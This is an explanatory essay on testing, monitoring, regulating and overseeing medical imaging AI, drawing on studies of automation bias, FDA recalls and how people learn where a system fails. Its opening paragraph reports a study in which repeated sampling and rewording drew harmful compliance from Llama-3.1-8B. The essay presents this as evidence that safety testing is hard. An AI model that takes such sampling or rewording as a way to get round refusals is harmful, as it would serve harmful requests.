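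It is also harder to decide what counts as passing a test when a model's answers vary. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a medical model that writes reports varies as much, one correct report on a film is weak evidence that its next report on the same film will be correct.

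### What monitoring can and can't catch

A product that reads a million films a year would process 1,000 from the 1-in-1,000 subclass and fail on about 500 of them. That is plenty of evidence if someone identifies the failures. The more dangerous errors tend to take longer to find. Doctors usually follow up a positive finding, so they soon discover a false alarm, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home, and the disease may turn up months later at another hospital.

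A hospital can look for these failures by having radiologists reread a random sample of films. If they reread 1% of the million films, the sample would include about five of the 500 failures, and the radiologists would catch those only if they read the films correctly themselves.

*Drift detection* monitors the images or the model's outputs for changes, so it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) identifies changes in patients and scanners as two common causes of drift. The drop described earlier, from 14% to 10.5% of hips flagged by the Adelaide model, would be clearly distinguishable from chance after about 1,000 hips, or four months in Adelaide. If the model instead began missing half of a fracture subclass that makes up 1 in 1,000 hips, the share flagged would fall by only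 0.05 percentage points, and detecting the drop equally clearly would take about 4.9 million hips. Drift detection is therefore good at catching a general decline but nearly useless for a rare failure, unless the hospital tracks that subclass separately.

A single incident report can reveal a rare failure, but only if someone notices the error, connects it with the software and reports it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database of incident reports and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. The search found nothing for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices in the study. The researchers matched reports by product and company name, so they may have missed some. Still, the absence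 of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

### What recalls reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices had 182 recalls in total, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of them, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route. Many failures evidently appear soon after release, when a product is used on more patients than it was in testing.

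Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues' results make this link less certain. In their data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But after they adjusted for other differences, the recall rate for devices with missing study information was only 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52. One reason may be that Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware, while Lee and colleagues did not. Devices that combined software with physical equipment made up about a quarter of the total but 29 of the 43 recalls.

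Neither study measures how often devices fail on rare subclasses, since a failure that nobody has noticed can't prompt a recall.

### What manufacturers publish and regulators ask for

Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices, of which 505 had a reported clinical study. Among those, 145 gave any information by sex (16% of all 903 devices) and 117 gave any by age (13%). A review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* found that fewer than 4% of FDA-approved devices gave information on race or ethnicity.

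Journal articles often lack subgroup data too. Walston and colleagues examined 545 published validation studies of commercial radiology products, and only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic subgroup and the results for it. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no reported results by age, sex or ethnicity for any product approved in Japan. Three products did have results by scanner manufacturer, and one lung nodule detector found 65% of nodules on one make of scanner and 69% on another.

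Even complete demographic tables would not reveal a failure like the one on collapsed lungs without chest drains.

US law requires little evidence for most of these products. About 97% of the devices in Windecker and colleagues' study reached the market through the *510(k)* route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that this lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, because the older device may never have been rigorously tested either.

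In January 2025 the FDA proposed asking for more, in draft guidance that covers AI devices from design to use in hospitals, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. According to *AI as health care*, an outlook by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA mainly wants developers to test performance across representative populations, deal with bias early and monitor their products for drift after release. These recommendations are not legally binding. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority publications, and Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

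Testing on a representative population is sensible but reveals little about rare subclasses. A representative test of 6,000 patients would include about six from a subclass of 1 in 1,000. If the model got all six right, its true failure rate on that subclass could still be as high as 39%. Regulators could instead ask for a minimum number of cases from each dangerous subclass, as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's "subsets of concern" would require. Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance that expires unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would make use of the cases that accumulate after release.

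A manufacturer that finds a failure may be able to fix it quickly. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 explains how a company can get a plan for future updates approved in advance and then make the changes it covers without applying again (summarised in Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). But the 299 error-free cases were run on the old model, so the updated model needs its own test. The company can reuse the same cases if it hasn't used them to train the update.

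## What do radiologists do when the AI is wrong?

Testing before release can't rule out every rare failure, so hospitals rely on radiologists to notice when the software is wrong. This safeguard fails if the software's answer changes what a radiologist sees or how carefully she looks, as it often does. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite contrary evidence. Researchers have measured it by deliberately giving radiologists incorrect AI advice.

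### Following a false alarm

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced it, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

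| Radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, an inexperienced radiologist typically graded two correctly and a very experienced one five or six. The radiologists never graded the mammograms without advice, so part of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice could exist because right advice helped them or because the 12 mammograms were harder. But these factors are unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

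People may respond similarly to bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Experience protected radiologists more from AI errors in a study of brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. The software raised a false alarm on half the scans. The table converts some of the published rates into counts, with three readers in each group.

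| Readers | False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI (of 30) | Same, with AI | Real aneurysms found without AI (of 36) | Same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 25 | 36 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 34 | 35 |

The inexperienced readers trusted the software, which helped them find 11 more aneurysms but also led them to lose confidence in 12 correct judgments and recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms instead of 9. The software helped the very experienced readers very little and did not harm their performance. Each group had only three readers, so differences between individuals could partly explain these results.

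False alarms like these would be common in practice. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm and the software matches the typical figures that Kim and colleagues cite, about nine in ten flagged patients would not have an aneurysm.

Wrong advice can also change what doctors do next, even when they read the image correctly. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes graded a breast image correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate, an effect that an experiment recording only diagnoses would not detect.

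### Trusting the software's silence

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists in their study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned it to catch nearly every aneurysm, and worried little about misses. Rare, catastrophic failures are often misses, and the best evidence on how people respond to them comes from British breast screening.

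In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's software, while a camera tracked their eyes. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
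| Sensitivity on cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the software's false alarms | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on cancers the software missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation on the software's false alarms | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

A typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it. People could find most of the 14 without help, unlike most of the cancers that Lunit's software missed in the earlier British study. The AI's misses here are therefore closer to alien failures than the errors in most other experiments.

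Surprisingly, the readers handled the false alarms better with AI than without it, perhaps because some of the scores were reassuringly low. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they read alone. The software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers marked anything when they used it. Taking reassurance from low scores could be dangerous for other patients. In the Seoul study, the same company's software gave a median score of only 33 to the cancers that radiologists had missed, so a reader who found 35 reassuring would dismiss many of them.

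Taib and colleagues had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI. Readers may have become more inclined to clear patients the second time, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as happened in the study. This could be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it, because sensitivity fell so much.

Eye tracking could in principle show whether readers missed a cancer because they didn't look at it or because they looked and dismissed it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets its gaze data as a sign of "reduced search effort". But the differences are tiny. A drop of 0.03 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation in a 25-second reading, and fixations on false alarms were only a fiftieth of a second shorter. Changes this small seem unlikely to account for the loss of four or five cancers in 14. Averages across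 a whole mammogram also can't show whether a reader's eyes ever reached the tumour.

Hall also reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong. The readers didn't know when it was wrong, so the errors themselves can't have caused the change. The software may have erred on mammograms that people also search differently, or the change may be due to chance. The gaze data are compatible with automation bias, but the fall in sensitivity is much stronger evidence for it.

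### Do explanations help?

If an AI showed the reasons for its answer, a doctor might notice when those reasons were bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The clinicians read descriptions, including chest x-rays, of patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely each of three causes was. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. The table shows their accuracy with an ordinary model and with a systematically biased one.

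| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Explanations recovered two of those points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI could be biased in this way.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller, more recent experiment with more encouraging results. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026) gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one grade. When the radiologists saw the wrong grade before deciding, they went along with it in 36.1% of cases. When the researchers added heatmaps, a type of saliency map, this fell to 17.8%.

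Heatmaps might not help as much with real errors, for two reasons. The radiologists read the mammograms with heatmaps last, after two rounds of practice. The researchers also changed the recommendations by hand, so the heatmaps presumably still showed what had led the model to its original answer, and a radiologist could notice that the heatmap didn't match the changed recommendation. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty process as the answer and may look consistent with it.

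Explanations may also add little when the AI is usually right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

### When readers are sceptical

Radiologists sometimes overrule software. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to check the marks that a first reader had made on the mammograms of 220 women. The first reader was sometimes another radiologist and sometimes a commercial product, and the four knew which in only half the cases. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software as when it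 came from another radiologist. Knowing who had read first raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%.

This is good evidence that people don't always believe a machine, but most of the advantage came from false alarms. Counting human and AI first readers together, the second readers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Some of the software's false alarms may also have been unusually easy to recognise. The second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

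The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct cancer marks by the software, while they dismissed none by a human first reader. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the software read first and 85.0% when a person did, mainly because the software raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct. At least one of the researchers worked for Hera-MI, the product's manufacturer, though the overall result was unfavourable to the product.

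So these radiologists doubted the software more than they doubted each other, whether it was right or wrong. They needed to doubt it mainly when it was wrong, and that requires knowing something about how it fails.

### How AI can help on average and harm the cases it misses

Most experiments in which AI gives a normal mix of right and wrong advice show a benefit. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch-led study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists separated the women with cancer from the others more accurately, although average sensitivity, specificity and reading time showed no clear change. Eye tracking showed that they spent longer on areas that contained real tumours. Jessie Gommers, one of the lead researchers,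 said that low AI scores seemed to reassure radiologists and help them move quickly through clearly normal cases. This reassurance saves time when the score is right, but it could also lead a radiologist to pass over a cancer that the software missed.

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

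| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with about 44% less reading work and no more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the true effect could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to check that the interval cancer rate was not much worse with AI, and it found that it was not. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

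MASAI and the British experiment can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The next table shows how, using an example of 1,000 cancers. The rates for cancers that the software misses come from Taib and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the software flags | 720 | 810 | +90 |
| 100 cancers the software misses | 71 | 39 | −32 |
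| All 1,000 cancers | 791 | 849 | +58 |

A trial would show 58 more cancers found, but it would not show that at least 32 women now go undiagnosed even though a radiologist working alone would have found their cancers. MASAI could not detect such a group, because each woman was in only one arm and nobody knows what the radiologists would have done with her mammogram in the other.

In this example the software does more good than harm unless missing one of those 32 cancers is about 2.8 times as harmful as missing one of the 90. MASAI gives some reassurance, because the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the standard group (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). If the software had led radiologists to miss many of the most dangerous tumours, these figures should have been higher in the AI group. They can't rule out harm to a small subclass. A much larger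 trial under way in England may be able to look at smaller groups. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What the experiments can't show

The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The advice was wrong for 30% of the main test cases in the studies by Dratsch and Pesapane and for 47% in the study by Taib and colleagues. By comparison, Lunit's software failed to locate only 13 of 328 cancers in the earlier British study, and those were difficult cases.

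Experiments may overstate or understate how often radiologists catch the software's mistakes in practice. A radiologist who sees frequent mistakes may become suspicious and check more carefully than she would in a clinic, where the software is nearly always right. On the other hand, she may take less care because she knows that no patient depends on her answer, and she often has no earlier images or medical history with which to question the software.

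The wrong advice also rarely resembled an alien failure. Pesapane's team chose errors of only one grade so that they would be plausible. Even the real false alarms in the aneurysm study were mostly loops and widenings of normal arteries, which people also mistake for aneurysms. None of these experiments tested what radiologists do when software clears an x-ray that shows a plainly displaced fracture.

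Most radiologists would probably overrule an AI that missed an obvious fracture, provided they noticed the fracture themselves. They may not, since most radiologists in the gorilla experiment never reported the gorilla. A failure can also have an alien cause and still look plausible. If software reports a collapsed lung because it has detected a chest drain, a radiologist who doesn't know about the shortcut might well believe it.

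Most of these experiments also end after a few sessions, while hospitals use AI for years. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found growths called adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 procedures done without AI (22.4%). The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the patients or the season may also have changed. If doctors do come to depend on AI, comparing their results with and without it after they have used it for a while would overstate how much it helps.

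### Does rarity make errors harder to catch?

People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When targets were rare, people stopped searching sooner and needed stronger evidence before reporting one.

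In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

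The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists there knew they were in a study. But motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should have tried harder with patients they believed were real.

Cancer is even rarer among the mammograms that software doesn't flag, which is where the software's misses are. Suppose 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, or 1 in 200, and software flags 1,000 women, including 45 of those with cancer. Cancer is then present in 1 in 22 flagged mammograms but only 1 in 1,800 of the others. A radiologist who learns from experience will search the unflagged mammograms less thoroughly, which is sensible most of the time. The laboratory results suggest that sensitivity falls as cancer goes from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,800, but nobody has measured by how much.

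Removing the cases the AI has cleared from the radiologist's workload doesn't solve the problem either. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers in the hospital study, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the mammograms in a typical North American programme would only raise the share with cancer from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Cancer would still be rare among the mammograms radiologists read, and nobody would check the ones removed.

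One proposed remedy is to insert known cancers into the daily work, as Evans and colleagues did, so that radiologists see more of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Inserting known cancers could still help a clinic estimate how many cancers it misses.

### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who studies an image before seeing the software's marks can search it without being influenced by them. Kunar tested this with students who had learned to recognise a few tumours. They viewed 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of which showed a tumour, and missed fewer tumours when they gave an answer before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks appeared immediately. The improvement was greatest when the marks were in the wrong place, and false alarms did not increase.

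This worked only if the students eventually saw the marks. When Kunar let another group choose whether to see them, they did so on only 34% of mammograms. They missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

Pesapane's experiment with radiologists was less promising. When they chose a grade before seeing the AI's answer, they changed a correct grade to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases. This was hardly better than when they saw the AI's answer first and went along with its wrong grade in 36.1% of cases. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because in some of the 36.1% the radiologists would have chosen the wrong grade anyway.

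The experiments may have had different results because they involved different kinds of error. Kunar's students had to find a tumour that was easy to recognise once they looked at it, and marks in the wrong place drew their eyes away. Pesapane's radiologists had to judge how suspicious something looked, and a second opinion can change a judgment at any time. If this is right, reading first should help most with a failure like the displaced fracture, where the abnormality is obvious to anyone who looks.

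Reading the image before seeing the software's marks helps only if the radiologist searches it thoroughly. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew that computer marks would follow searched less of the image beforehand, as if relying on the marks to catch what they missed. A hospital could require radiologists to record their findings before seeing the software's, and could let the software add suspicions but not remove theirs. Radiologists' correct findings would then stand even when the software marked nothing, but so would their false alarms.

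### Showing uncertainty

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that systems should display the probability of each output. Telling people only a system's overall accuracy doesn't show them which outputs are wrong, and may not help at all. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, had about 600 people without medical training search for tumours with systems that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of them. The half who were told the figure missed just as many tumours as the others, and raised more false alarms with the two less accurate systems.

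A confidence score for each case gives a clue to whether the AI is wrong, and a hospital can use it to decide who makes the diagnosis. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest x-rays from patients who might have a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier x-rays, and physicians were more accurate on the difficult ones. Having the model read each x-ray first and sending the uncertain cases to physicians gave better results than using either alone.

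A rule that sent in-between scores to a radiologist could have caught the fracture that the Adelaide model missed, because its score was below the operating point but probably above those of nearly all the unfractured hips. But the rule would not refer cases where the model is confidently wrong, and if radiologists no longer read the "easy" cases, they lose the chance to notice an alien failure that might be among them.

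### Changing the threshold

AuntMinnie quotes Taib's team as recommending that manufacturers set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss its false alarms. The team's results support this for experienced readers. Sossavi's second readers also corrected false alarms more often than misses. Inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study believed many of the false alarms, which suggests that such readers would be worse at dismissing them. The best threshold for a specialist centre may therefore be wrong for a trainee on a night shift.

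Lowering the threshold also adds marks, and Taib's team warned against that too. Their readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. A manufacturer can avoid the trade-off only by building a more accurate model.

Even a very low threshold leaves some cancers unmarked, and these would be the ones the model scores as least suspicious. Radiologists would have more reason to trust the absence of a mark than they would at a higher threshold, so they might be even less likely to find these cancers.

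## Can people learn when to trust a system that fails in unfamiliar ways?

A radiologist who trusts all her software's answers equally may trust it the right amount on average and still be badly wrong about some patients. To adjust her trust to each case, she needs to recognise where the software tends to fail.

### How much can overriding gain?

Suppose the software is right on 98% of ordinary cases but only 50% of a subclass that makes up 2% of all cases. The radiologist, working alone, is right on 90% of both. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

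| Who decides | Errors on ordinary cases (of 9,800) | Errors on the subclass (of 200) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 196 | 100 | 97.0% |
| Radiologist | 980 | 20 | 90.0% |
| Radiologist on the subclass, software on the rest | 196 | 20 | 97.8% |

Overriding the software on the subclass raises accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but it prevents 80 of the 296 errors. If errors on the subclass are especially dangerous, it prevents a larger share of the harm than of the errors.

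The gain depends on her ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Each time she overrides the software on an ordinary case, she replaces an answer that is 98% reliable with one that is 90% reliable. If she mistakes about one in ten ordinary cases for the subclass, or 1,000 cases, she adds 80 errors and cancels the whole gain. The example also holds only if seeing the software's answer doesn't lower her own accuracy, and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that.

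Some subclasses are easy to recognise. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76. Radiologists usually know when a child has this disease, so they could learn to rely more on their own judgment for these patients. However, the count leaves out cases where fewer radiologists disagreed, which are the ones where the software was most likely to have misled somebody.

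### Learning a system's error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019; unrelated to the paper of that name on error consistency) studied how people learn a system's *error boundary*, the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also reject Marvin's advice and get the right answer from a computer, which earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the right answers at random, so players could learn only when Marvin failed, not how to judge the objects themselves.

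In one player's game, the AI adviser, Marvin, failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then separately on small blue ones, but later made another mistake on a small red one. She made few mistakes after about 45 rounds, once she had worked out that colour didn't matter.

Players scored higher when one rule described the failures, such as "red squares", than when there were two, such as "red squares or small circles". They scored lower when they could see more features of each object. Players still improved over time when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to half.

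The payoffs may explain part of that last result. With occasional failures everywhere, accepting Marvin's advice on a "safe" object earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so knowing the rule was worth less. But the researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is.

Medical failures look more like the hard version of the game. The collapsed-lung model had a simple rule, that it did worse on patients without chest drains, but it still caught some collapsed lungs in those patients and missed some in patients with drains. Marvin's players also learned the correct answer after every object, whereas in the example above, the software makes one error on the subclass per 100 cases, and the radiologist may not hear about it for months.

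### When an update changes the boundary

A user's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

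The team tested this by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a 150-round game. For some players, the new Marvin failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it failed on objects it used to get right. Despite the higher accuracy, these players scored lower than players whose Marvin never changed.

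To measure the problem, the researchers define a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They also propose a way to raise it by adding a second penalty during training:

**Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right**

A larger λ discourages new errors more strongly. In tests on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

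A good compatibility score would not have protected the doctor. Of every 100 patients, the old version was right about 95 and the new version is wrong about only 2. Even if both errors are new, the new version is still right about 93 of those 95 patients, which gives it a score of 98%. It scores this well even though the new errors fall on the group of patients for whom she had learned to trust the system. Manufacturers that can get future updates approved in advance would need to tell users for which kinds of case the system has become less reliable.

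### Generalising from a few answers

Most people try a system on a few questions, rather than studying it for 150 rounds, and then guess how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

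For most random pairs of questions, seeing the system's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A statistical model trained on the responses predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour made people doubt that the system could handle advanced chemistry, while a right answer had little effect.

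Expecting someone who solves one problem to solve similar ones is a reasonable way to judge a person, but it works less well for language models. When Llama-2 70B correctly tracked soccer players who swapped positions, people became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

A more capable model can therefore perform worse in practice. Vafa and his co-authors imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable problems, which she would never have given the weaker model, and get wrong answers.

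The researchers then scored how well eight real models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 ranked first under the assumption that people would use a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It ranked last under the assumption that people would require 99% confidence, as they might when mistakes have serious consequences. But those last scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they were based on predicted beliefs rather than real users' choices. All eight models are also old. The result suggests that more capable models were not easier to judge. It is weaker evidence that they were more dangerous.

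People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If a run of errors justified lowering an estimate from 95% to 75%, people would lower it only to about 85%.

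### Do errors on easy tasks cost more trust?

People might lose more trust in a system that fails at an easy task than in one that fails at a hard one. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after errors on easy tasks, and ask whether such errors also change what people do.

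The experimenters showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own instructions, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The experimenters drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is what the chance is worth to the bidder, so a person who doesn't mind risk and expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents.

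Seeing more errors lowered people's bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing errors on hard ones, and this gap did not widen when they saw several errors.

Difficulty may still matter. The published uncertainty allows a true gap of roughly 3 cents, which is half the effect of seeing five errors instead of one. Errors on easy tasks also lowered people's stated expectations of AI's usefulness more than errors on hard tasks did. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. That last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

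Anthis and his co-authors explain the main result by separating two properties of a system's failures: *alignment*, which is how well they match what the user expected, and *clarity*, which is how certain the user is about where the system succeeds and fails. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, yet people rely on one without hesitation because they know what it can do. Failing on simple diagrams is surprising, but the pattern is as easy to spot as failing on complex ones, especially since participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. If clarity matters more than alignment, the two groups should bid about the same.

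The experiment didn't vary clarity, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. The researchers suggest testing it by linking errors to something people rarely notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by telling some participants what the pattern is.

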